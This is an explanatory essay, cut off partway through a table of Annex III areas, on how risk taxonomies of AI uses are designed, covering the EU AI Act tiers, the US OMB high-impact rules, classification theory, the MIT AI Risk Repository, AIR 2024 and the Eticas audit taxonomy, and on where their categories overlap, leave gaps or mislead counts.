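# How risk taxonomies of AI uses are built and where their categories fail

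## What is a risk taxonomy of AI uses, and what should a classification do?

A risk taxonomy of AI uses sorts the things people do with artificial intelligence into categories by how much harm they might cause. A use is an AI system applied to a stated purpose in a stated setting, such as software that screens job applicants for a hospital or a model that scores loan applicants for a bank. Legislatures write these taxonomies into law, governments issue them as instructions to their own departments, and companies include them in the terms customers must follow when using their models. Researchers also make them, mostly to count and compare. These taxonomies differ from the scales developers use to grade a general-purpose model's capabilities, which rate the model before anyone has applied it to a particular purpose.

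People sort AI uses by risk because the uses vary so widely. Email spam filters use AI, and so does some of the software behind decisions on welfare claims. A single rulebook for both would either burden spam filters with needless paperwork or leave welfare claimants with almost no protection. *Risk levels*, a short guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, places spam filters among the vast majority of AI applications, which face few or no rules, while benefit assessments and credit scoring face strict ones. Legislators applied the same reasoning in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that they amended in July 2026. They wrote in the European Commission's *Recital 26*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, that the type and content of the rules should fit the intensity and scope of the risks. The Act therefore has four tiers, which are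 categories that each represent a level of risk and carry a set of duties.

### What follows from a category

Placing a use in a tier requires someone to do something or stop doing something. The EU bans uses in its top tier. *Artificial intelligence act*, a public guide from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, gives social scoring and predictive policing as examples. A July 2026 amendment, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added to the ban systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material.

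One tier down, a provider (the party that develops or markets the system) has to meet requirements on testing, transparency and human supervision before selling the system in the EU. Providers must also enter most of the systems on Annex III, the Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses, in an EU database, according to Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024), a copy of the original text. The same duty applies when a provider concludes that a listed use is not high-risk under an exemption in Article 6(3). Legislators kept this duty in 2026 but simplified it, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe. They also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, so much of this tier does not yet apply.

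The US federal government regulates its own departments' use of AI in a similar way, but with one label instead of four tiers. In memorandum M-25-21, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) calls an agency's use of AI "high-impact" when the output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then follow a minimum set of practices, which, according to the National Law Review's summary, include testing before deployment, a written impact assessment, adequate human oversight, and a remedy or appeal for the people affected. An agency that does not comply must safely stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them, and that officer can also waive a requirement in writing, for instance where meeting it would make people less safe.

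Categories also shape statistics. US federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence services, must list their AI uses at least once a year and publish a version of the list. Anyone counting the government's high-impact AI uses will start from these lists, so the total will depend on which uses officials classified as high-impact. A change in the total from one year to the next can reflect different decisions by officials as well as changes in the technology.

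### System, use and harm

Much confusion about risky AI comes from failing to distinguish the system, what someone uses it for, and the harm that might result. Suppose a software company sells three customers the same version of a tool that reads, summarises and ranks documents.

A marketing team gives the tool customer reviews and trade articles and reads the ones it ranks highest. A hiring department gives it job applications, which recruiters open in ranked order, stopping after the first thirty in a busy week. A benefits office gives it claims for financial support, with medical letters and bank statements, and caseworkers take the files in ranked order with the summary on top.

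That is one system with three uses, and the possible harms are distinct from both. The marketing team might miss a complaint that many customers share. A good applicant might be ranked thirty-first. A benefits claimant might lose the rent money because a summary left out one line of a doctor's letter. None of this may ever happen, and the same harm can arise in all three places, since a leak of the documents would expose somebody in each. A taxonomy of systems would therefore group the three customers together, and a taxonomy of harms would put a leak from any of them in the same category. Only a taxonomy of uses has a reason to separate the customers. Whether it should, and where each belongs, depends on details that the sketch leaves open, such as what the company wrote in its instructions and what the staff do with the lowest-ranked files.

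The EU AI Act defines the three notions separately. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's glossary, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition does not cover what the outputs are for. The glossary addresses use through "intended purpose", which covers the context and conditions of use that the provider has set out in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers what people can be expected to do with the system against those instructions. The gap between system and use is widest for general-purpose AI systems, which the glossary defines as systems that can serve many purposes.

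The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. Engineers often multiply the two, but the Act gives no formula, and it is hard to see where the numbers would come from. Whoever applies the definition must decide how a one-in-ten chance of a wasted afternoon compares with a one-in-a-million chance of a death. A "serious incident", by contrast, is harm that has already happened: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

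The common labels "high-risk AI system" and "high-impact AI" apply the adjective to the software, although both EU legislators and OMB were classifying uses. OMB makes this explicit. A tool can be part of a sensitive process without being high-impact, as long as its output is not a principal basis for the decision. Human review of the output does not by itself take the use out of the category.

### Three ideal properties

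*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of how large classifications work in practice outside AI, offers a useful standard for judging categories of AI uses. Its cases include the racial categories of apartheid South Africa, a scheme of nursing tasks, and the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to record causes of death. The book defines a classification system as a set of boxes, literal or metaphorical, into which people put things to do some kind of work.

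On their account, an ideal classification system has three properties. It sorts by a consistent principle, as when a clerk files letters by date of receipt or a genealogist orders people by descent. Its categories are mutually exclusive, so each item belongs in exactly one. It is also complete, with a place for everything in the area it covers, including, in botany, newly discovered plants.

No working system that Bowker and Star examined had consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage, and they doubt that any could. People disagree about principles, ignore them or mix them. A library that shelves by subject will still keep its rentable best sellers by the door and its rare books under lock. Doctors cannot always agree which disease a patient has, especially when the disease is controversial or stigmatized. Complete coverage takes money and effort that people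 may not want to spend, and some have little reason to welcome it, such as a developer when a new species is found on a valuable building site.

This finding comes from a handful of case studies, most of them of large bureaucratic schemes, and simpler systems come closer to the ideal. Filing letters by date of receipt meets all three requirements fairly well, as long as every letter is stamped. But filing by date is easy because the date is on the page, whereas the risk of an AI use can't be read off directly. Designers have to sort uses by features they can see, such as the sector, the purpose, the technique or the kind of person affected, and trust that these track risk well enough.

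### Mixed principles, overlaps and gaps

The fault that follows most directly from sorting AI uses by visible features is mixing principles of classification. The Council of the EU's public guide illustrates the banned tier with social scoring (a purpose), facial recognition (a technique) and "nudifier" apps (a kind of product). Its high-risk examples include both transport, which is a whole sector, and recruitment, which is a task found in every sector. The guide simplifies the much more exact AI Act, so it would be unfair to judge the Act by the guide's wording. Still, a reader cannot tell from these examples how to classify a system that uses facial recognition to unlock a phone, or a bus company's use of AI to write its newsletter.

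Library scholars have long had two ways of arranging categories when things differ in several respects. One is a hierarchy, a tree in which every category sits inside one broader category. The nursing scheme, for example, originally grouped 336 tasks into 26 classes and those classes into six domains. The other is to describe each item by facets, which are independent aspects that each have a short list of values. Star (1998), in *Grounded Classification*, traces this method to the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan in the 1930s and contrasts it with schemes that give each document one rigid place in a universal hierarchy. The facets of an AI use might be sector, purpose and person affected, and the hiring department's ranking tool would get a value for each.

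An overlap occurs when one use fits two categories. The Council of the EU gives chatbots as an example of limited risk, and recruitment tools are an example of high risk, so a chatbot that interviews job applicants fits both. Overlaps do little damage if the rules let both sets of duties apply or state which category takes precedence. Otherwise, the person classifying the use chooses, and has an obvious motive to choose the category with lighter duties.

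A gap is the opposite case, in which a use fits no category. The usual remedy is a residual category for whatever fits nowhere else, with a name like "other" or "not elsewhere classified". Adding one makes any scheme complete on paper, so such completeness proves little. The designers of the ICD scattered "not elsewhere classified" throughout the lower levels and never allowed it as a top-level category, so that unclear cases would not pile up in one place.

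A classification can be useful despite these faults. The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is organised by at least four overlapping principles, yet health authorities have used and revised it since the 1890s. Some of its features had nothing to do with disease. According to Bowker and Star, the original list had about 200 entries because no more would fit on the census sheets of the day. A flaw in a risk taxonomy matters when it assigns duties wrongly, so that a use that needs testing is exempt, or one organisation has duties that another avoids for the same activity.

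### Shared categories and the work of coding

A taxonomy also has to serve people who want different things from it. Bowker and Star describe a health insurer whose doctors wanted very fine categories so they could bill for each procedure separately, while data-entry staff and hospital administrators wanted fewer, broader ones. Any choice of how many categories to include would therefore favor some of these groups over others.

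Groups with such different interests can still work together around a shared thing, which sociologists call a boundary object. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, developed the idea from the early years of a zoology museum at Berkeley, where amateur collectors, professional scientists, university administrators and a wealthy patron all dealt with the same species and Californian terrain but attached different meanings to them. A boundary object is loose enough for each group to adapt to its own needs and stable enough for all of them to recognise. "High-risk" may be one, since a regulator, a company's lawyers and an academic can all use the phrase without agreeing about what it covers.

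A coder then assigns actual cases to the categories. This step is called coding, and the coder can be a compliance officer, a civil servant, a research assistant or, sometimes, a language model. *Understanding Classification*, a textbook chapter, argues that principles have to govern coding as much as the design of the scheme, and that following them consistently does not make the original design choices good.

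Coders can apply a scheme inconsistently even when its design has no flaws. Death certificates show how this happens. A 1927 manual for combining causes of death listed some 8,300 terms, which allowed 34 million combinations, and full instructions would have filled 61 volumes of a thousand pages each. Doctors, who mostly find the task boring, settled for a good enough answer, as people do when they have too many options. The studies that Bowker and Star cite found that doctors have favourite categories, that these vary by region, and that autopsy findings often differ from the code on the form. Where the family will see the certificate, syphilis may also be recorded as heart failure, or a suicide as a stroke, to avoid shame.

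People who classify AI uses work from shorter lists, but their choices have greater consequences for their own organisation. If two benefits offices run the same ranking tool on the same kind of claims and only one records the use as high-impact, claimants at the other don't get the testing and appeal that come with the label, and the public inventory shows one high-impact use instead of two.

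## How are the taxonomies built?

People who write risk taxonomies mostly work in one of four ways. Legislators negotiate a list. Some researchers combine published frameworks. Other researchers read laws and company policies line by line and list every risk they find. Auditors and incident analysts start from cases, such as a system they tested or a reported accident, and group what they find. Each method limits which risks the taxonomy can include. If researchers draw their categories only from company policies, for instance, the taxonomy will omit any risk that no company has forbidden.

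### Negotiated lists

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council negotiated changes before adopting it in 2024. Annex III came out of that bargaining. Its entries had to win enough votes, but nobody had to show that they followed one principle or covered every dangerous use. That is a poor way to get a tidy classification, but unlike a research team, legislators can weigh the burden of a duty against the harm it prevents and answer to voters for the result.

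Lawmakers also name more risks than they regulate. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) mapped the risks mentioned in government and AI company policies onto one scheme with 45 mid-level categories. EU law mentioned 23 of these, but the AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven. The paper suggests that policymakers often limit binding rules to what companies can feasibly follow. The gap is probably smaller than these counts imply, because the 23 include risks from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also binds companies.

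### A method with stopping rules

Taxonomy designers who don't have to win a vote can follow a published procedure. AI risk researchers cite one from information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computing. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) set it out in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. They surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They found no stated method in 30 papers, and judged that in 24 papers the researchers had proposed whatever categories made sense to them.

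Their own definition is strict. A taxonomy is a set of dimensions, each dimension has at least two characteristics, and every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. In symbols:

T = {D_i, i = 1, …, n | D_i = {C_ij, j = 1, …, k_i; k_i ≥ 2}}

Here T is the taxonomy, D_i is one of its n dimensions, and C_ij is one of the k_i characteristics in that dimension. For AI uses, one dimension might be the person affected, with the characteristics "job applicant", "employee", "customer" and "anyone else". The exactly-one rule makes the characteristics mutually exclusive and complete, which covers two of Bowker and Star's three ideal properties. OMB's high-impact label meets the definition with the smallest scheme allowed, one dimension with two characteristics (high-impact or not). Two categories are enough for OMB, which only wanted to trigger a set of duties, but Nickerson and colleagues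 thought a taxonomy that small would not usually be useful because it barely tells objects apart.

The designer first chooses a "meta-characteristic", the broad feature from which every characteristic in the taxonomy should follow. The choice depends on what the taxonomy is for. In Nickerson and colleagues' example of classifying computer platforms, a taxonomy for buyers who care about processing power would use processor speed, memory and operating system efficiency. A taxonomy for buyers who care about what they can do with the machine would use the user interface and the number of applications that can run at once, so it would group the same computers differently. Without a meta-characteristic, researchers may collect many unrelated features and hope that a pattern emerges. Nickerson and colleagues admit that in their own work the meta-characteristic sometimes became clear only partway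 through, when they asked what theme their draft characteristics had in common.

Many disagreements about how to classify AI uses seem to come from differences in purpose. A regulator deciding which uses need testing before release would pick features that predict harm, such as whether someone can lose money or liberty because of the output. A statistician tracking how AI spreads through the economy would pick the sector and the size of the organisation. Neither list is wrong, but neither would serve the other purpose well.

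The designer then works in rounds, either starting from cases and looking for features they share, or starting from theory and checking it against cases. Under earlier social science guidance, researchers picked one direction and finished there, whereas Nickerson and colleagues let them do further rounds. The rounds end when the draft meets a set of conditions. The objective ones are that it satisfies the definition and meets whichever of eight further conditions the designer selected at the start. Five more are matters of judgement. The taxonomy should be concise enough to hold in mind, robust enough to separate objects that differ, comprehensive enough to include every known object in its field, extendible when new kinds appear, and explanatory, so that readers can learn something about an object from its place in the scheme.

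Conciseness and robustness conflict, and designers who choose different conditions may build different taxonomies from the same material. Nickerson and colleagues accept this because they want useful taxonomies and doubt that anyone could define a correct one. The only sufficient test of usefulness they can offer is that other people use the taxonomy, and they concede that this is circular. The test works even less well for law, because companies will use Annex III whether or not it is good.

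*An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) added to the 2013 guidance, which few designers of AI risk taxonomies seem to have followed. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) reviewed such taxonomies and found that they fell short of the 2013 standard. Of the 65 documents collected by March 2025, only eight explicitly defined risk, and 25 did not describe their method in any detail.

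### Merging earlier frameworks: the MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, a team led from MIT, combined these scattered schemes into a common reference, a public database of risks classified under two taxonomies.

In April 2024, they began with a keyword search of Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers. The search and suggestions from experts gave them 17,288 separate records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts with software that learns from their decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, provided they had also passed certain minimum numbers, so they never looked at 9,343 records.

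The reviewers had named four key papers that any good search should find, but the software's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. When they switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records.

They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. The keyword search found 21 of these, slightly less than half. Another 13 came from following citations and nine from experts.

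The rules for inclusion mattered as much as the search. The team kept only frameworks that covered risks across several sectors and places. They excluded frameworks limited to one sector, country, kind of risk or tool, and anything not in English. These rules are reasonable for an overview, but someone who wants to know what can go wrong when a hospital screens job applicants will find only what general frameworks happen to mention.

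The team then copied each risk category and subcategory into a spreadsheet as the source presented it, with its description and page number. They sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers pick the published framework that best suits their purpose and try to code every item with it. They study the items that don't fit, change the framework to accommodate them, and try again. This is faster than building categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting framework shapes how researchers see everything else.

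No single framework fit all the documents. Some described how or why risks arise, using broad categories such as "diffusion of responsibility". Others described particular hazards and harms, such as misuse or noisy training data, without exploring causes. Broad causal categories were too vague to organise the specific harms, and a list of harms would leave out the causes, so the team built two taxonomies and coded the risks in both.

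They based the causal taxonomy on a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It had eight pathways to dangerous AI, which combined two times (before or after deployment) with four causes (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently by the AI itself). Three rounds of revision followed. Coders found "cause" impossibly broad, since it seemed to take in intent and timing as well, so the team replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that a tool is not an actor, any more than a gun is, and "actor" became "entity". The coders also needed somewhere to put risks that came from neither people nor AI, because one paper had mentioned aliens. The final version asks three questions about each risk:

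| Dimension | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI, other |
| Intent | Is the outcome an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| Timing | When does the risk occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

This taxonomy fits the strict definition from information systems, since it has three dimensions and each risk gets exactly one answer in each. This works largely because of the answer "other", which also covers risks that belong under two answers, such as a risk that arises both before and after deployment.

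For the domain taxonomy the team started from a 2022 scheme by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, with six areas of risk from language models. One team member coded 100 risks with it and found no good place for technical failures or attacks on AI systems, so the team added a seventh area. After another 100 risks, they rewrote labels that applied only to language models and added a subdomain on the welfare and rights of AI systems. The remaining 577 risks led them to split one subdomain in two, separating AI that pursues its own goals from AI that has dangerous capabilities. They later added multi-agent risks, which brought the total to 24 subdomains. The seven domains are:

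1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation belongs under both misinformation and malicious use, and in such cases the coder picks the most relevant one.

Slattery and colleagues released the database in August 2024 with 777 risks from 43 frameworks. By March 2025 it held 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks, and *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest count as 1,725 risks from 74.

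These totals count spreadsheet entries, so if ten frameworks each list privacy violations, that makes ten entries. The total of 1,725 is therefore not a count of separate ways AI can cause harm. The 1,612 entries in the 2025 version also included 87 that the team discarded when coding for cause, because they didn't fit its definition of risk, and 135 that gave too little information to code.

### Extracting categories from policies: AIR 2024

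Zeng and colleagues thought that taxonomies built from academic literature neglected what governments and companies had written, so they built theirs, AIR 2024, from 24 policy documents current at the time.

Eight of the 24 documents came from governments: the EU's GDPR and AI Act, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and five Chinese regulations and standards. The other 16 came from nine developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and set out what people may not do with the developers' models. The team left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and 01.AI as too general to add new categories. They also left out developers' documents on how they will decide whether a model is safe to release.

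Zeng and colleagues read every line of the policies by hand and avoided language models because they feared the models would make things up. When two policies described the same risk in different words, they reworded it as one category. For example, OpenAI's policy barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional, and Google's policy for its Gemma models barred unlicensed practice of such professions. They treated the legal, medical and financial parts as common to both policies. The Gemma policy also covered accounting and government services, which no other developer mentioned, so each became a separate category.

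They then combined the 314 specific risks into 45 groups, those into 16 larger groups, and those into four top categories. For example, advice in heavily regulated industries, automated decision-making and the unsafe operation of autonomous systems all fall under "operational misuses", which is part of the top category of system and operational risks. The other three top categories are content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks.

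The team made 132 of the 314 categories by combining lists. They paired each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race, age and pregnancy, with every kind of discriminatory activity, which produced 60 categories. They paired privacy violations with types of sensitive data in the same way, which produced 72. Sixty categories from 20 characteristics implies three activities, so listing the activities and characteristics separately would have covered the same combinations with 23 entries.

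Public and private lists overlapped most in their broad headings. Every set of company policies mentioned harassment, criminal activity, privacy violations and sensitive data, but the policies agreed less on the details. The taxonomy lists 11 specific forms of harassment, from bullying to doxxing (publishing someone's private details), and no company named more than six. The three jurisdictions also shared some concerns, including automated decision-making, discrimination and privacy. The paper counts seven shared categories but names ten, and it gives the number in the US executive order as 20 in one place and 16 in another, so its totals are best read as approximate.

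Some risks appeared only in government rules or only in company policies. The executive order warned against using AI in ways that undermine workers' rights or worsen job quality, but no company policy did. Only Stability AI, which makes image generators, specifically addressed non-consensual nudity. EU legislators added it to the AI Act's banned tier two years later. Subverting state authority appeared mainly in Chinese regulations and the policies of Chinese companies. DeepSeek and Baidu, the two Chinese developers in the sample, covered more than 90% of the categories in China's 2023 rules for generative AI. The rules also name high-security services such as medical information, but the two companies addressed these only with disclaimers that put the risk on the user.

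Together, the company policies named more kinds of risk than the government ones. Zeng and colleagues conclude that governments may have room to add requirements without burdening some companies further. The comparison only weakly supports this, because they chose companies for the detail of their policies, which would lengthen the companies' list in any case. Forbidding customers to do something is also much less work for a company than testing, documenting and monitoring its own product to comply with a law.

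AIR 2024 also records whether a policy mentions a risk but largely ignores what duty follows, which is a serious gap for anyone comparing tiers. The paper gives subliminal manipulation as an example of a "high-risk" category in the AI Act, when the Act bans it. The taxonomy is best read as a record of what these governments and companies had written by mid-2024. President Trump revoked the US executive order in January 2025, EU legislators have since amended the AI Act, and companies rewrite their policies often. AIR 2024 shows one such change by treating OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 policies separately, as the newer one no longer had a category for military and warfare.

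### Working up from cases

When builders start from cases, each category has at least one real example. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), Li and colleagues analysed 499 publicly reported incidents with generative AI and sorted them by the type of harm, how it occurred and who experienced it. Stanley and Lettie, in a report for the US research organisation MITRE, built a taxonomy from 135 incidents with chatbots.

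Taxonomies built from incident reports include only harms that somebody noticed and reported. A job applicant whom a ranking tool places too low to get a call will probably never learn why, whereas a chatbot's insult to a customer can be on social media within an hour. Such taxonomies will therefore have detailed categories for embarrassing outputs and sparse ones for unexplained rejections, the kind of harm that worries regulators of hiring and credit.

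Auditors can find some harms that nobody reports, because they test a system without waiting for a complaint. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) draw on audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors, from tools that predict reoffending to government chatbots. They work for Eticas, which sells such audits. They acknowledge that the taxonomy's structure reflects the work they happened to get, and that its categories are most developed where repeated audits required them to devise tests. Harms in organisations that never hire an auditor will also be missing from the taxonomy.

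### Causes, events and harms in one list

Whichever method they use, the builders mistakenly list causes, events and harms side by side, as though these were the same kind of thing.

Suppose a software firm, racing its competitors to sell hiring tools, cuts testing short and releases an unreliable one. The tool ranks older applicants less accurately than younger ones, and some older applicants lose jobs they should have had. The MIT domain taxonomy has separate subdomains for competitive dynamics, lack of capability or robustness, unequal performance across groups, and unfair discrimination. Each covers one stage of this example, so a document that mentions all four stages adds four entries to the database. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the database does not separate risks that matter because of what they lead to, such as a poorly trained model, from risks that matter in themselves,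 such as harm to a person.

The mixture makes testing harder as well as causing double counting. Someone testing the hiring tool has to know what to measure (who loses out), where to look (the ranking of older applicants) and what to recommend (more testing, better data). A flat list doesn't show which entries serve which purpose.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues propose to fix this by separating risks, mechanisms, and causes and interventions. A risk is an abstract harm, such as worse outcomes for members of a protected group. A mechanism is a concrete way the risk appears. The list of risks leaves out causes and interventions, such as unrepresentative training data or a fairness constraint, which the auditor considers when making recommendations. The researchers compare this to how doctors distinguish a disease from its symptoms and its treatment.

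Version 3.0.0 of their taxonomy, from July 2026, has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Each subcategory names a risk and has a separate field for its mechanisms. For example, they list four mechanisms under disparate impact on protected groups: compounded disadvantage for people in several protected groups, barriers for people with disabilities, poorer service for some groups, and unequal allocation of jobs, credit and other opportunities. They split a risk if assessing it would take two different test methods, and merge two risks if they would always test them together.

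Their worked example shows why the separation is useful. One risk is that a model leaks personal data. This can happen by disclosure, when someone enters the data during use and the model later reveals it to another person, or by memorisation, when the model repeats data from its training. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade the two on different scales. Disclosure reaches the most severe band at a 60% leak rate and memorisation at 30%, because, they reason, people whose data the model memorised had no idea they were exposed. They then applied the disclosure scale to published benchmark results for a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model leaked email addresses in 0% of trials with no prompting examples, 51% after one example of a leak and 84% after three, so it received the worst grade. An auditor with a single entry called "privacy" would have had no reason to use two scales. The example relied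 on existing benchmark data, though, and shows only that the procedure can be carried out from start to finish.

The remedy is incomplete even by its own standard. One of the 10 top categories is governance, meaning poor accountability, documentation and compliance. Galdon Clavell and colleagues explain that systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before deployment. By that account, governance is a cause of discrimination, yet it is listed as a category equal to bias and fairness. The line between mechanisms and causes is also blurry, since they call "dataset bias" a mechanism and "unrepresentative training data" a cause.

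Outsiders can't easily check how well the separation holds elsewhere, because Eticas has published 32 of the 70 subcategories and describes the mechanisms only in its worked examples. It keeps the other mechanisms private because it sells the audits that use them. The separation is still a good idea, and other designers could use it without adopting the taxonomy.

### How design choices fix what people can count

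Builders' early choices, such as which documents to include, affect the totals people later count with a taxonomy. When the first version of the MIT database came out, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that 51% of the risks were attributed to AI systems and 34% to humans. In the spring 2025 version, after the MIT team had added 22 documents, the shares were 41% and 39%. These percentages describe the risks listed in the selected documents, so they can change when the selection does.

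A source's wording can also introduce errors. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "the model generates biased output". Coders followed the text as written, so they attributed this risk to AI even where the original writers probably blamed the developers.

The ranking of two risks can reverse depending on whether one counts risks or documents. In the 2025 version of the database, exposure to toxic content accounted for 8% of the risks and unfair discrimination for 6%, but only 33% of the documents mentioned toxic content, while 63% mentioned unfair discrimination. The writers who covered toxic content had divided it into more separate risks. The figure a journalist or minister uses will affect what seems urgent, but neither figure measures how likely or how serious the harm is, and the database does not record either.

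Merging or splitting categories changes what readers can count from a taxonomy. An early draft of the domain taxonomy had a subdomain for lethal autonomous weapons, but the team later merged it into a broader one that also covers cyberattacks and mass harm. Anyone who wants to know how many frameworks include autonomous weapons now has to search the individual entries.

A reader could extract four, 16, 45 or 314 categories from AIR 2024. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024) lists it among 13 documents added in December 2024. Together those documents brought in only about 300 new entries, so the MIT team can't have entered all 314 categories separately. If it had, this one paper would have made up roughly a quarter of the database.

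These categories are now applied to much more than the documents they came from. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, includes classifications that Simon Mylius generated automatically using MIT's scheme. In April 2026, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), the MIT team and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mapped more than 1,000 governance documents onto several existing taxonomies. That is over forty times as many documents as Zeng and colleagues read by hand, but Zeng and colleagues could add a category whenever a policy needed one. Researchers who sort documents into existing categories will notice a missing one only if they keep track of what doesn't fit.

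Categories are easier to merge later than to split. If a government's inventory records CV screening and shift scheduling separately, an analyst can add them together to get a total for employment. But if it records only "employment", an analyst who wants to know about CV screening has to ask every department again.

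## Which uses do laws and company policies call risky?

Hiring and welfare benefits appear on nearly every official list of risky AI uses. The lists differ more on who must comply, how much the AI must contribute to a decision, and what happens to risky uses that aren't listed. EU legislators wrote a closed list, while OMB gave US agencies a general test and a list of uses presumed to meet it. Lawmakers in Colorado and South Korea combined a test with a list of broad fields such as employment and lending. AI companies also write rules, which bind only their customers.

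### What the EU bans

The top tier of the EU AI Act is the list of banned practices in Article 5. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, counts nine. The article has ten entries, because legislators put intimate material made without consent and child sexual abuse material in separate points. The other eight are:

- manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques, where this is likely to cause significant harm
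- exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same likelihood of harm
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
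- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer such things as race, religion or sexual orientation
- live remote biometric identification by police in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding abduction victims

Almost every ban in the AI Act combines technique, purpose, place and effect, and a use that lacks one of these elements often falls into the high-risk tier. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, has the current wording of the bans. Four techniques appear both in those bans and in the high-risk list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*.

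| Technique | Banned | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | At work or in education | Anywhere else, or at work for medical or safety reasons |
| Predicting who will offend | Solely from profiling or personality traits | By law enforcement, where profiling is not the only basis |
| Biometric categorisation | To infer race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | To infer other sensitive or protected attributes |
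| Remote biometric identification | By police, live, in public places, outside the exceptions | Other uses that the law permits |

The word "solely" in the second row can determine whether a use is banned. A police force that predicts crime from personality profiles alone is breaking the law. If it adds each person's criminal record, the system probably moves into the high-risk tier, where the force may use it subject to conditions, even if the predictions are no better.

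The two newest bans apply differently to providers and deployers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July amendment, a provider breaks the law by selling a system that is meant to produce the forbidden material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer, the party using the system, breaks the law only by using it with the intention of making that material. It may therefore be illegal to sell an image generator without safeguards but legal to use it for holiday pictures.

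### High-risk products

An AI system can enter the EU AI Act's high-risk tier through product safety law. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, this happens when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws in Annex I of the Act, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery.

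Legislators saved themselves work by borrowing a classification that manufacturers already knew. But the product laws were not written with AI in mind, and they require outside assessment of some products for reasons unrelated to safety. Under the 2026 amendment, a product that needs assessment only because of radio spectrum or electromagnetic interference, with no effect on health and safety, no longer meets the second condition.

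The amendment also narrowed the first condition, because legislators thought the old definition of "safety component" could make systems high-risk without good reason. AI that a manufacturer uses solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, user assistance or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, AI that predicts where a lift's passengers will be waiting serves efficiency, so it isn't a safety component unless a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open.

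Legislators removed machinery almost entirely from this part of the Act by moving it to a section of Annex I whose products follow their own sectoral rules. They told the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. High-risk AI in a factory robot should therefore be subject to similar requirements under a different law, but someone comparing lists may wrongly conclude that the robot has become less risky.

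### The eight areas of Annex III

A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The annex has 25 entries in eight areas, and some entries cover several uses.

| Area | Listed uses | Examples of what is left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation by sensitive attributes, emotion recognition | Checking that people are who they say they are |
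| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Components with no safety role |
| 3. Education | Admissions, marking, setting the level of education, detecting cheating in tests | Timetabling |
| 4. Employment | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, monitoring, allocating tasks by personal traits or behaviour | Translating the staff newsletter |
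| 5. Essential services | Public benefits, personal credit scoring, life and health insurance, emergency calls and triage | Detecting financial fraud; car insurance |
| 6. Law enforcement | Assessing victims, offenders and evidence; polygraphs; profiling | Managing the police car fleet |
| 7. Migration and borders | Polygraphs, risk assessment, asylum and visa applications, identifying people | Verifying travel documents |
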